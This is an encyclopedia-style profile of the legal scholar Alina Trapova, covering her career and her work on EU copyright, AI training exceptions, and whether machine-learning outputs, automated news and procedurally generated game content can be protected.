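# Alina Trapova: intellectual property scholar at University College London

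## Education, earlier posts and present role at UCL

Alina Trapova is a legal scholar who works on copyright and the limits of the European Union's power to legislate on it. In January 2023 she joined the Faculty of Laws at University College London (UCL), where she teaches intellectual property law and co-directs the Institute of Brand and Innovation Law. She is also a managing editor of the Kluwer Copyright Blog, which covers new cases and legislation. Her main published argument, developed in her doctoral thesis, is that EU copyright does not protect text, images or music produced by a machine-learning system unless a human being's creative choices have shaped them.

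Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to decide who may copy their works or make them available to the public. In the EU, much of this law comes from directives, which each member state must write into its own law. A national judge who is unsure what a directive means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The Court interprets the directive, and the national judge then decides the dispute.

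Under the Court's test of originality, a work must also be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. In early 2026 the Court applied this test to a critical edition of a text already out of copyright. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) for January to March, such an edition can qualify unless technical considerations, rules or other constraints dictated its preparation and left no room for creative freedom. The work must also be identifiable with enough precision and objectivity. Under a December 2025 judgment on applied art, a court may consider the creative process and the author's intentions only where the finished object expresses them, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025.

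In a seminar for the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (CIPIL) at the University of Cambridge, Trapova compared EU, UK and US law on whether developers may copy protected works to train machine learning systems, and on the separate question of whether copyright protects what those systems produce. The recording, CIPIL's *Generative AI and Copyright Law* (2023), dates from November of that year. Her own research has dealt mostly with the protection of outputs. She also spoke on that subject when she returned to Cambridge in March 2025, in the talk in CIPIL's *Copyright and Related Rights* (2025).

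### Training and first posts

Trapova took her first law degree, an LLB, at the University of Sheffield. She followed it with an LLM in intellectual property law at Queen Mary University of London, where she specialised in trade marks and copyright, according to CopyrightX's profile *Alina Trapova* of March 2020. (CopyrightX is a copyright course with its base at Harvard Law School.)

Trapova came to academic work from practice. Her profile at The Conversation mentions a period in private practice. She also worked on legal policy at IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, and at the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs. At EUIPO, she was legal assistant to the president of the Boards of Appeal, which hear challenges to the office's decisions, under a traineeship scheme called the Pan-European Seal Programme. The IFPI and EUIPO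 posts date from before March 2020, when CopyrightX listed them as past work.

She was also an external expert and rapporteur on an EUIPO project to make the procedures of appeal bodies across the EU's decentralised agencies more similar. She belonged to a Queen Mary group that advised the Ukrainian government on setting up a specialised intellectual property court.

Her doctorate is from Bocconi University in Milan. While there, she was a research assistant and coordinated the LLM in European Business and Social Law, according to *Alina Trapova*, a profile published by JUS, a Norwegian provider of legal training. She taught intellectual property to law and non-law students, and to fashion and design students at two Milan schools, the Milano Fashion Institute and the Accademia del Lusso. During the doctorate she spent time at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.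 She defended her thesis, *EU Copyright Law and Machine Learning: A Net of Authorship Claims*, in 2021, and Bocconi awarded it cum laude. Her Bocconi page as a doctoral candidate, *Alina Yordanova Trapova*, lists research on artificial intelligence "from the perspective of a balanced internal market", a phrase she later used for her standard of good EU copyright legislation.

### The liability of internet intermediaries

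She wrote one of her early publications with Maria Lillà Montagnani of Bocconi's law department. It is about whether companies that run online platforms are liable for illegal material their users upload.

For years the E-Commerce Directive gave online companies conditional immunity from liability for their users' illegal conduct. It covered three kinds of service: carrying data across a network ("mere conduit"), storing temporary copies ("caching") and storing material for users ("hosting"). A company that provided one of these was immune as long as it had no involvement with the information it transmitted. Under Article 14, a host also had to be unaware of the illegal material, or act quickly to stop the illegality once it learned of it. Article 15 forbade member states to impose any general duty to monitor. A video site therefore had no duty to search its servers for pirated films, but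 it did have to act when a studio pointed one out.

Montagnani and Trapova (2019), in *New Obligations for Internet Intermediaries in the Digital Single Market*, argued that new EU rules were undoing this arrangement while formally leaving it in place. They considered the new copyright directive, an amended directive on audiovisual media services, and the European Commission's guidance on unfair commercial practices. Under these texts, platforms were expected, among other things, to monitor content, sign licences with rightholders, run systems for flagging and reporting, and design their sites so as not to mislead consumers. What a platform had to do depended on whether the content infringed copyright, was harmful (hate speech, or material unsuitable for children) or misled consumers.

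The argument centres on a conflict between filtering and immunity. The Court of Justice had gradually come to associate knowledge of infringing content with an "active" role, one that goes beyond neutral and automatic processing of uploads. The new rules encouraged platforms to install automatic filters, but filtering gives a platform some control over what appears, which suggests an active role. A platform that installed filters could therefore lose its immunity under the old rules. Filtering every upload also looks a lot like the general monitoring that Article 15 ruled out.

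The Commission's answer was that a platform does not become active by taking such measures as part of applying its own terms of service, particularly when it processes large volumes automatically. Montagnani and Trapova thought the inconsistency remained, and they had a point, since the Commission's reading of a directive does not bind the Court. But their article is dated January 2019, before the copyright directive of 17 April 2019, so on copyright they were assessing a law that was not yet final.

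They concluded that conditional liability was giving way to "organisational liability", under which a company's legal exposure depends on how it has organised itself to handle each type of content. On their account, two sites that host the same illegal clip could differ in their liability because one has better filters and procedures.

Trapova also worked on anti-piracy enforcement as an external expert and rapporteur for a European Audiovisual Observatory project evaluating online piracy of sports events. Live sport is hard to protect through notices because a match has lost most of its value by the time it ends. The European Commission issued a recommendation on the problem in 2023. Its November 2025 assessment, summarised in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's roundup for that quarter, found that the recommendation had done little to curb piracy of live events. The apparent reasons included some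 hosting services' failure to deal effectively with notices and certain intermediaries' reluctance to cooperate with rightholders.

### Nottingham and UCL

Trapova moved from Milan to the University of Nottingham as assistant professor in law and autonomous systems. She presented the thesis there in a talk, which the university's Commercial Law Centre wrote up. She named human authorship, originality and an identifiable work as the three requirements for any copyright claim.

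She was a lecturer in intellectual property law at UCL in 2025, when the law firm Lewis Silkin listed her as a speaker at an event. She has taught the intellectual property module of the LLB and the copyright module of the LLM. She planned to add comparative law to the copyright teaching and to organise parts of it around the fashion, video game and journalism industries. She has also worked with others to study how machine learning is used in creative work in video games and journalism.

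Sir Robin Jacob leads the Institute of Brand and Innovation Law (IBIL), which dates from 2007 and is one of the few university research centres in the UK that deal only with intellectual property. Trapova runs its series on generative AI and copyright, which has separate streams for inputs (what developers may train on), outputs (who, if anyone, owns the results) and policy. It also holds closed roundtables under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

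One of these roundtables, in November 2024, discussed academic publishing. Technology companies had been asking publishers for access to their catalogues. In *Report on a roundtable on academic publishing and genAI deals*, Trapova (2024) writes that some publishers signed without consulting their authors, others let authors opt in, and a large group was said to be still negotiating. Many of the authors' contracts are older than large language models. Courts interpret a contract by what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean when they signed it, so, she argues, a publisher whose old contract does not cover AI has to ask the author for permission. Attendees worried that developers had already used a great deal of scholarship without asking. They also felt that the public would benefit more from models trained on authoritative research than from models trained on material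 scraped from X or Reddit.

A roundtable in October 2025 discussed the visual arts and an unusual British rule on authorship. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, and their author is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". With a generative model, that could in theory be the designer of the architecture, the technicians who trained it or the person who typed the prompt. Many participants wanted to repeal the section, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Report on a roundtable on the visual arts, generative AI, and copyright*. Others agreed that it was currently redundant but feared that repeal would prompt lobbying for something worse. The roundtable was held under the Chatham House Rule, so none of these opinions can be attributed to Trapova.

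She was still co-director in March 2026, when IBIL and a research hub on generative models held a workshop at UCL for lawyers and computer scientists. She also sits on the editorial board of the *Interactive Entertainment Law Review*.

### AI training and the roundups of EU case law

Roughly every three months, Trapova writes a survey of EU copyright law for the blog with João Pedro Quintais of the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam. The surveys cover judgments of the Court of Justice, opinions of its Advocates General (independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges decide) and policy developments. IViR's publication list includes instalments from as early as April 2021. *EU copyright law roundup* (Trapova and Quintais, 2026), published on 6 July, covers April to June.

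This series has increasingly dealt with AI training. Training a model requires a developer to collect and copy works, and EU law gives the rightholder the exclusive right to make even temporary or partial copies. A developer without a licence therefore needs an exception. The 2019 directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market has two for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, if the developer has lawful access to the material and the rightholder has not opted out.

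Both conditions have caused trouble. In October 2025 a Danish court held that a website had opted out properly by prohibiting data mining on an ordinary web page linked from its footer. The owner did not also have to put the prohibition in robots.txt, the file that automated crawlers look for. Lawful access is even less clear. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright across the genAI lifecycle* (2026), participants at the UCL workshop pointed out that neither the legislation nor the courts had made clear what happens when a developer scrapes something that is free to read online but is itself an infringing copy.

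National courts have started to rule in cases against AI companies. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA, the German music collecting society, which complained that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics from its repertoire. OpenAI said it would appeal. In London the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main infringement claim against Stability AI during the trial, so the High Court's judgment that month did not settle whether training AI models infringes copyright. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) for April to June reported that both disputes were heading to appeal courts.

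Britain left the EU before it had to implement the 2019 directive and never adopted the two exceptions, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright and AI policy in the UK in 2025* explains. The government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, received 11,520 responses to its consultation, and abandoned the plan in March 2026.

The roundups of 2025 and 2026 relay all this without arguing for a view on whether training should be free. Trapova's signed report of December 2024 goes a little further, calling the commitment to transparency in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, "commendable". She means the requirements that companies providing general-purpose models have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. This is a modest position, since one can welcome disclosure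 whether or not one thinks training needs a licence. Her report also mentions a doubt from the roundtable about how anyone would check that a company had told the truth about its training data.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs web portals in Hungary, sued Google Ireland in Budapest, alleging that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and that Gemini had reproduced them in answers to users between June 2023 and May 2024. Its claim rests on Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers a neighbouring right over online use of their publications. A neighbouring right is similar to copyright but protects investment or performance and does not require originality. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two on training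 and two on the chatbot's answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the training questions. He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar (2026) still discussed the questions, warning that some of his views were provisional. He accepted that training involves copying protected works, but he thought the mining exception generally permits that copying. He also thought this result was unchanged by the "three-step test", a general limit under which copyright exceptions must not, among other things, unreasonably harm rightholders.

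Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers is less favourable to Google. Gemini can use retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up current web pages while it composes an answer. At the UCL workshop, three days after the hearing in Luxembourg, participants had complained that no coherent legal framework governed this technique. Szpunar began to outline one. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, whether the publisher's reproduction right is engaged depends partly on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer merely relates the facts, which nobody owns, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

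The provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them. This is similar to the organisational liability that Montagnani and Trapova described in 2019, because in both cases a company's liability depends partly on the safeguards it has built.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with the chatbot's answers, and the headline is fair on those, but the opinion favours developers on training. The opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar in treating the training questions as hypothetical, they may well not address them, and a binding answer on whether Article 4 covers training AI models would have to wait for another case.

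## Who is the author of a machine-learning output

Trapova's doctoral thesis examines whether anyone holds copyright in a picture or piece of music produced by a machine-learning system, leaving aside disputes over training. According to Babbar and Stuart Aguiar's *Artificial intelligence and EU copyright law* (2022), a write-up of her Nottingham talk, the big question when she began in 2017 was who had the right to commercialise art created by AI. Trapova (2021), in *EU Copyright Law and Machine Learning*, considers the law up to 1 December 2020 and concludes that often nobody has an author's claim to such output.

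Most scholars who had studied the question already thought that a machine cannot be an author. Many argued from the usual justifications for copyright (it rewards labour, encourages people to create and protects their personality), which only make sense for human beings. Trapova reached the same conclusion by breaking the technical process into stages and looking at what a person does in each.

### Machine learning as automation

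Trapova objects to the term "artificial intelligence" as a buzzword without concrete legal content, whose meaning shifts as the technology develops. Her main complaint is that "intelligence" suggests a machine that creates on its own. The secretariat of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, had defined AI-generated output as output produced without human intervention. She replies that no system could do this yet, because somebody always has to start the process. She prefers a description from a report for the European Commission, "sophisticated tools in the hands of human operators", and adds that the tools are very highly automated.

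Calling something a tool does not settle who the author is. A photographer who uses a camera is still an author, but a tool can also do so much that its user is not one. Trapova's own term, "ML-generated work", is also problematic because "work" presumes that copyright exists. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition had recommended "output" for that reason. Trapova mentions this advice in a footnote but mostly keeps "works".

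Trapova is interested in how machine learning changes who decides what the result will look like. A programmer of older software had to write out every step in advance, and so largely decided the features of the result. A machine-learning system extracts patterns from many examples, and nobody specifies those patterns beforehand.

### What an author has to do

Trapova takes the three requirements she named at Nottingham (a human author, originality and an identifiable work) from the Court of Justice's case law. A claimant must meet all three. The Court refused in 2018 to protect the taste of a cheese because the taste could not be identified precisely.

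Trapova draws on the American copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who argues that an author both conceives a work in detail and controls its execution. Ginsburg and Ali Budiardjo illustrate this with *The Little Prince*, in which the prince asks the aviator to draw him a sheep. The aviator is the sole author because the prince supplies only a general idea, while the aviator decides on the sheep's size, shape and colour and then draws it.

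Her argument relies heavily on the Court's 2011 judgment in *Painer*, on portrait photographs. The Court held that a photographer can make creative choices before taking the picture (pose, lighting), while taking it (angle, framing) and afterwards (which snapshot to use, how to develop it). In another case that year, it held that football matches are not works, because the rules of the game leave no room for creative freedom. Trapova infers that a court must examine how something came about as well as the finished thing. The finished thing can mislead, as it did in an experiment by Ahmed Elgammal's team at Rutgers University, where 75% of the audience took machine-generated pictures for human work.

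When a work is made with a device, the claimant has to show a link between their choices and the result. Trapova calls this "originality causation", citing the law professor Daniel Gervais for the phrase. This requires more than ordinary causation, because switching on the system is necessary for a picture to exist but does not determine how it looks.

### The four parts of the process

Trapova takes her division of the machine-learning process from a 2017 study by Jessica Fjeld and Mason Kortz of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The inputs are existing works used as training material. The learning algorithm is software that identifies their characteristics. The trained algorithm, which most people now call the model, contains what the software has extracted and generates the outputs. She borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the learning algorithm is the seed,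 the data are the soil and the trained algorithm is the grown plant. For simplicity, she assumes that a single team runs the whole project.

One of her examples is a series of nude portraits by the artist and coder Robbie Barrat. He used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real paintings, which the generator never has access to. The discriminator's output is used to adjust the generator, whose images gradually come to resemble the paintings. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues, who developed the technique, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

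Barrat compares himself to Sol LeWitt, an artist who left instructions for others to carry out. He sees the dataset as his way of setting rules, and he says the GAN misinterpreted them because it would otherwise have produced perfect nude portraits. The four parts of Trapova's legal chapter fit these pictures well, although the chapter does not return to them.

Barrat assembled the training set. If he made free and creative choices in doing so, rather than gathering every nude he could find, he may have copyright in the collection as a database. If software collects the images automatically, the collection has no human author. Trapova doubts that many teams could show creative choices, because they mostly select training data for technical reasons. A team that fails the originality test might still have the EU's database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying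 or presenting data. Labelling may count as verifying or presenting data, but it may also count as creating new data, and the right does not cover investment in that. Neither right extends to the pictures the model produces.

**Learning algorithm.** EU law treats code as a literary work, so whoever wrote the learning algorithm probably has copyright in it, whether or not that person belongs to the team, but the right covers only the code. In October 2018 a French collective called Obvious sold a GAN portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, at Christie's for $432,500. It then emerged that Barrat had written the code and put it online under an open-source licence. He received no credit or money from the sale. He said he saw nothing legally wrong with this, and on Trapova's analysis writing the code did not make him an author of the portrait.

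The team may also give feedback while the system is learning. Trapova accepts that this could be creative, but she thinks the causal link between the feedback and a feature of the final picture is "very stretched", and that the team may have too few options to make a free choice.

The thesis relies most heavily on its analysis of the trained algorithm. A neural network has an architecture, which programmers design in advance, and weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Trapova expects technical constraints to leave programmers little creative freedom in designing the architecture. Training then adjusts the weights by a mathematical procedure that no person directs and that, in a network with many layers, no person could follow. She finds that this stage fails all three requirements: it has no human author, it involves no free choices,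 and the weights change constantly, so no one can identify them precisely.

The third reason is weak. Weights change during training, but afterwards a developer can save them in a file and copy it exactly. The weights are also irrelevant to whether the portrait is a work, and a portrait is easy to identify. A court does not ask whether a camera's shutter mechanism is original before it protects a photograph. The lack of control is a much better reason. Barrat chose the paintings and the method, but the training produced the departures from ordinary portraiture, which make the pictures interesting. By his own account, these departures were misreadings of his rules.

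A system may generate thousands of output images, and someone has to choose which to show. Trapova compares this to the photographer's choice of snapshot in *Painer*. Her table of claims answers whether such a selection is original with "Yes, possibly, but is it enough?", and she leaves the question to be decided case by case. Barrat might have the strongest claim to authorship here, provided his selection showed some creative judgment of his own.

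### The argument

Put as a series of steps, the argument of the thesis is:

1. Copyright requires a human being's free and creative choices.
2. Those choices must cause the features that make the result original.
3. In some machine-learning processes, automated training determines those features and nobody's choices do.
4. Copyright therefore does not protect the outputs of those processes.

The first step is settled in EU law, and the second follows fairly directly from the word "own" in "own intellectual creation". The third is a factual claim about particular processes, so people are likely to disagree about it most. Trapova accepts that the facts vary. In *The Next Rembrandt*, programmers had a system analyse all of Rembrandt's paintings pixel by pixel to generate a new one. She thinks the programmers' creative choices were most likely sufficient for copyright.

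Trapova is less careful in her final chapter, where she argues that the outputs must belong to the public domain because a highly automated process always drives the trained algorithm. A digital camera also turns light into an image automatically, but the photographer is still an author because the pose, lighting and framing he or she chose reliably appear in the picture. A better question is how much of the picture a person's decisions determine. They seem to determine little of the nude portraits, but may determine a good deal more of *The Next Rembrandt*.

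### Prompting, selecting and editing

The thesis predates today's prompt-driven systems, and its assumption of a single team does not fit them. Someone who types a request into an image generator has usually had no part in collecting the data, writing the code or training the model, so any claim to authorship has to rest on the prompt and on what the person does with the results. Trapova comes close to discussing prompts when she describes "seed material", meaning templates or rules that influence a trained model while it generates, but her table of authorship claims has no row for it.

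The Little Prince's request for a sheep is in effect a short prompt, and on Ginsburg's test it does not make him an author. Longer prompts are harder to judge. In *Skating between human magic and machine, the fragile fate of generative AI*, Jenkins (2026) discusses a Munich judgment on three logos whose owner claimed to have used AI as a sculptor uses a tool. The court accepted that AI output can qualify for copyright if human creative choices dominate it, but found that none of the three logos qualified.

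The prompt for the first logo was two lines long. For the second, the plaintiff drafted and tested a prompt of about 1,700 characters, but the court found its descriptions too general. The prompt described a modern, minimal design and let the model choose which colours to add, much as a client might brief a human designer. For the third, the plaintiff requested several rounds of changes, including white-skinned fingers and a new version of a broken image, which the court considered technical or minor.

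This result follows from Trapova's argument. Image generators normally produce a different picture each time they run the same prompt, and the differences cannot come from the prompt. What stays the same (a handshake, a bell, a flat style) is often so general that it counts as an idea, which copyright does not protect. There are exceptions. For example, someone who pastes in their own poem and asks for the spelling to be corrected is still the poem's author.

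Jenkins is uneasy about the judgment. Courts normally infer the free choices from the finished work, but the Munich court seemed to want evidence of the process from people who use AI. Jenkins finds this hard to reconcile with *Cofemel*, a 2019 case on clothing in which the Court of Justice held that one standard of originality applies to every category of work. *Painer* also shows that a simple portrait can qualify. Jenkins suggests, very cautiously, that the old British test of labour, skill and judgment might be a starting point for recognising the work that goes into such outputs. That test might give some weight to a week of careful prompting, whereas Trapova would give it none unless the prompts shaped the expression.

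The Court of Justice's most recent major ruling on originality, the December 2025 judgment on applied art in *Mio* and *konektra*, at first appears to support Jenkins. Furniture manufacturers had accused retailers of copying their dining tables and shelving. Useful objects face the same test as anything else, according to the Court's press release of 4 December, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). A national court may not treat the creative process or the author's intentions as decisive, even where the finished object expresses them. That gives less weight to process than Trapova's reading of the earlier cases does.

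But the case concerned furniture, and the dispute was not about whether humans had designed it. The judges also told national courts to "seek out and identify the creative choices" in an object, but a generated picture may seem full of creative choices without showing who made them. For this reason, Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that claimants who have used AI should have to reveal more about how they worked, and calls the ruling a missed opportunity to say so.

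This seems a good answer to Jenkins. The legal test can be the same for everyone even if the evidence needed to meet it differs. A court can infer authorship from the object only if a model could not have made the choices. The drawback is that people who keep no prompts or drafts may lose claims that deserve to succeed.

The ruling also makes it harder to base a claim on selection alone. According to codozasady.pl's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs*, the Court said that a wide choice of shapes, colours or forms does not show originality, because the choices made must bear the imprint of the author's personality. A user who keeps the best of two hundred generated images has chosen freely but perhaps not creatively. The photographer in *Painer*, by contrast, had already arranged the sitter's pose and the background before choosing a print. Someone who arranges forty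 generated images into a picture book has a stronger claim than the user who keeps one, though it would probably cover only the arrangement, not the individual images. The Court also held that museum exhibitions and professional recognition do not decide originality, and presumably neither does an auction price like that of *Edmond de Belamy*.

Editing is the most promising way to restore the causal link, because the person makes the changes directly. If an illustrator repaints the figures in a generated scene, the new figures are the illustrator's expression, as the thesis requires. But copyright would cover only what the illustrator contributed. Wolters Kluwer notes that infringement under *Mio* requires someone to have recognisably reproduced the original creative elements, so a competitor who copied only the untouched background would probably not infringe.

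Claimants may not want to separate their own contribution from the machine's. The creator of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an AI-generated picture, refused to do so when dealing with the US Copyright Office. In the EU, copyright arises without registration, so the question might not come up until the creator sued someone for copying.

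## Tests of the argument in newsrooms and video games

Most of the examples in Trapova's thesis come from art, where machine-learning output was still fairly new. She later applied the argument to two industries that use automation routinely. She studied news with Péter Mezei of the University of Szeged in Hungary, and video games with Enrico Bonadio, another intellectual property scholar.

### Automated news and originality

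In *Robojournalism*, a 2022 article in *GRUR International*, Trapova and Mezei asked whether EU copyright protects news reports written by software, and whether European newsrooms' use of such software gives any reason to change the law. The article combines legal analysis with a survey of software suppliers and a review of research on journalism.

The main technology is natural language generation, which turns structured data into text. Retresco, a German company, worked with the German Football Association on football reports, and textOmatic supplied the news site FOCUS Online with weather reports. The Guardian had a system for financial news, "Guarbot". In the Netherlands, software from the Swedish company United Robots generated reports on 60,000 local football matches in one season. These subjects all involve plenty of figures, and readers mostly want to know what happened. Trapova and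 Mezei thought that the software could not yet explain why it happened.

They distinguish assistive technology from generative technology. A journalist who uses software to search a spreadsheet still decides what to write, so the copyright questions are much the same as for a photographer with a camera. Generative technology produces the text itself, with little human involvement. Some generative systems follow fixed rules, while others use machine learning.

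Human journalists also work under constraints. The Reuters handbook, for example, covers story length, basic structure, consistency of style and words to avoid. In *Football Dataco* (2012), the Court of Justice applied its case law on such constraints to football fixture lists. In a 2019 case on German military reports from Afghanistan, the Court left the national judge to decide whether the reports were original, but Advocate General Szpunar doubted that copyright could cover purely informative reports.

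Trapova and Mezei infer that a routine match report may fail the test even if a human writes every word, in which case it hardly matters whether software was involved. They also point out that most journalists keep a fair amount of freedom even when they follow a handbook, and that constraints can make a writer more inventive. This caution seems right, since the Court held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an author can express creativity through the choice, sequence and combination of words, and it has never set a minimum length.

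### From match data to published story

Trapova and Mezei divide text generation into six steps, taken from the computer scientists Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale. Suppose Rovers, playing at home, concede an early goal and then beat Town 3–1. A data feed supplies the scorers, the goal times and the new league table. The software would then work roughly as follows.

| Step | In the match report | Could the choice be original? |
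|---|---|---|
| Content determination | Include the goals and the league table, leave out the throw-ins | No, because selecting facts is closer to an idea than to expression |
| Discourse planning | Open with the comeback, then give the goals in order, then the table | Yes, within the limits of editorial policy |
| Sentence aggregation | Put the two late goals in one sentence | No, because the information largely dictates the grouping |
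| Lexicalisation | Write "came from behind" and not "recovered" | Possibly, though a single word may be too little |
| Referring expressions | Write "Rovers" first, then "the home side" or "they" | No, because such choices are minimal |
| Linguistic realisation | Get the tenses, word order and spelling right | No, because the rules of grammar dictate the result |

Structure and wording could therefore support a copyright claim, but only if a person chose them. For example, a sports editor might write the template "[winner] came from behind to beat [loser]" and a rule that makes the software use it whenever the winning side conceded first. The software only fills in the names, so the published wording is clearly linked to the editor's choice. This phrase is too common to be original, but a wittier template might qualify. If a machine-learning model picked the phrase instead, no person chose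 it, so the originality causation that Trapova's thesis requires is missing.

Trapova and Mezei don't separate these two situations clearly enough. They say that a court should look for choices made by people rather than by the system. But when they go through the six steps, they mostly ask whether each kind of decision is creative. For instance, they write that discourse planning would certainly involve free and creative choices, but they don't establish who makes them.

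Someone at the newspaper may then edit the report. They have probably written something original if they add a paragraph on how a half-time substitution changed the match, but not if they only check the score and publish the report.

### The Dreamwriter ruling

A court in Shenzhen had already ruled on machine-written articles, in what Trapova and Mezei describe as the first such ruling anywhere. The technology company Tencent claimed copyright in articles produced by its Dreamwriter software, and in December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court agreed that copyright protected them. The court found that the editorial team had exercised selection, judgment and skill, that its creative choices were directly connected to the software's output, and that the output was more than minimally creative. The copyright belonged to the publisher, as the editors' employer.

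Trapova and Mezei cite the ruling mainly as a sign that the question has become practical. The ruling fits their approach fairly well, because the court looked for people whose choices had shaped the text. But an EU court might not accept the same choices, because setting up software in advance can determine the wording closely, as a template does, or hardly at all.

Rekas and Liu (2025), in *Authorship and AI*, write that the United States and China have reached "apparently opposing conclusions" on AI-generated content. Farmaki (2023), in *The player, the programmer and the AI*, recounts that a US federal court in 2023 rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to register an artwork that his AI system had generated, and called human authorship a "bedrock requirement". But the Shenzhen court also relied on human contributions, so on these two cases alone, the countries may differ less over whether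 copyright needs a human author than over how much that person has to do.

### What the suppliers and newsrooms showed

For their survey, Trapova and Mezei examined ten companies from Germany, France, Sweden, Norway, Italy and the UK that sell text-generation services. They recorded seven things about each, including how it sold its service, what people did in the process, how many languages and clients it had, and what its terms of use said.

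The companies disclosed little. Four did not say whether their product was fully automated, and RADAR, a British service, required editorial control. The article says that a majority claimed full automation, which can only mean a majority of the six that disclosed their level of automation. Half of the companies published the number of languages they offered, from 6 at United Robots to 110 at AX Semantics. Syllabs reported more than 800 clients and AX Semantics more than 500, but those totals were not limited to the news industry. Labsense and United Robots each reported more than 100 media clients.

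Only four companies put their terms of use online, and these mostly did not address copyright. AX Semantics and Retresco required customers to supply their own data. None of this establishes whether a newspaper or its supplier would own a template written by the supplier's staff.

Trapova and Mezei combined the survey with earlier research on newsrooms. In one set of interviews, journalists stressed that a human editor had to check even sports and financial reports. Systems were expensive to build, so mostly large organisations built them. Publishers seemed to care more about producing new material quickly than about saving on staff. By one estimate, automation might replace about 15% of journalists' jobs and 9% of editors'.

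They concluded that European newsrooms' use of the technology did not justify changing a copyright system centred on human authors. They argued that any claim by software companies that their products were automated could be "simple window dressing", since newsrooms still intervened before publication. Any creative editing would attract copyright as usual. They also rejected the claim that the market would fail without new protection, because they thought speed, wider coverage and more time for investigative work were incentive enough.

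They had a reservation about the neighbouring right for press publishers because it does not depend on originality and so might protect automated reports that copyright leaves free. They suggested that it could matter more than copyright for this kind of journalism.

The conclusion follows from existing law, but the evidence for editorial control is rather weak. The survey covered suppliers, and journalists have an obvious interest in saying that software needs journalists. The public may also have trouble telling which stories have a human author, so a rival might not know that it could copy an unprotected weather report. An earlier study of news agencies, which Trapova and Mezei cite, found at least two that produced partial stories from templates without telling readers.

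The effect on readers was harder to judge. In *Robojournalism*, their Wolters Kluwer summary of the study, Trapova and Mezei warn that mass automation could devalue journalism as a whole, because readers would come across the less creative automated pieces more often.

### The study after ChatGPT

Parts of the study have quickly become outdated since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A large language model can write commentary or a feature from a prompt, as well as a match report from a table of results. It has no separate stages for planning the structure and choosing words, so an editor has to make those choices through the prompt or by editing the output. Cost is also less of a barrier, since a small newspaper can subscribe to a chatbot without developing anything.

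Trapova and Mezei largely set aside the legality of training data, reasoning that automated news uses facts, which copyright does not protect. That was reasonable for league tables and temperatures, but it does not apply to models trained on other people's articles, as the press publishers' lawsuits over chatbots illustrate.

Their legal conclusion has held up better because it does not depend on how the software works. According to CADE's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, a summary of an EU briefing, member states broadly agree that copyright requires "significant" human input. In 2025, Italy made explicit that works created with AI tools can qualify for copyright if they result from human intellectual effort. The European Parliament has consistently opposed copyright in purely AI-generated content.

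It is still unclear how much a person must edit, select or arrange a model's output for copyright to protect the result. This matters a good deal for newspapers, because Trapova and Mezei expected editing to bring automated stories within copyright.

### Developers and players

Video games raise a further difficulty because a game can generate new material long after its developers finish it. In procedural content generation, software builds parts of the game, such as maps or levels, so designers do not have to make each one by hand.

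The older method, procedural generation, follows rules. A program might start from a random number, place some rooms, join them with corridors and check that the player can reach the exit. DLA Piper's *Decoding generative AI controversy through the lens of play* (2025) gives the example of "Rogue-likes", games with randomised dungeons or levels, named after the 1980s game *Rogue*. *No Man's Sky* uses the method on a much larger scale. A founder of its developer, Hello Games, claims that the game can create 18 quintillion unique planets, and the company is said to have made it with just ten developers. *AI Generated Video Games Are Coming* (2023) points out that much of this is not technically AI.

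In newer systems, a machine-learning model can generate the content, sometimes during play. The trade body Video Games Europe says in its position paper *AI and Copyright* (2024) that the industry has used AI to generate backgrounds and terrain for at least a decade. It urges policy makers to be cautious about changing the law while the technology is still developing.

Farmaki describes Bonadio and Trapova's chapter for a handbook on property law as an analysis of European copyright and patent law. She says it focuses on who is the author of what players create in a game, and on whether AI-driven procedural generation can be original.

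Farmaki argues against the developers' claim where a model generates endless maps during play, because she considers their connection with any one map too weak to make it their own intellectual creation. Like Trapova, she relies on originality causation.

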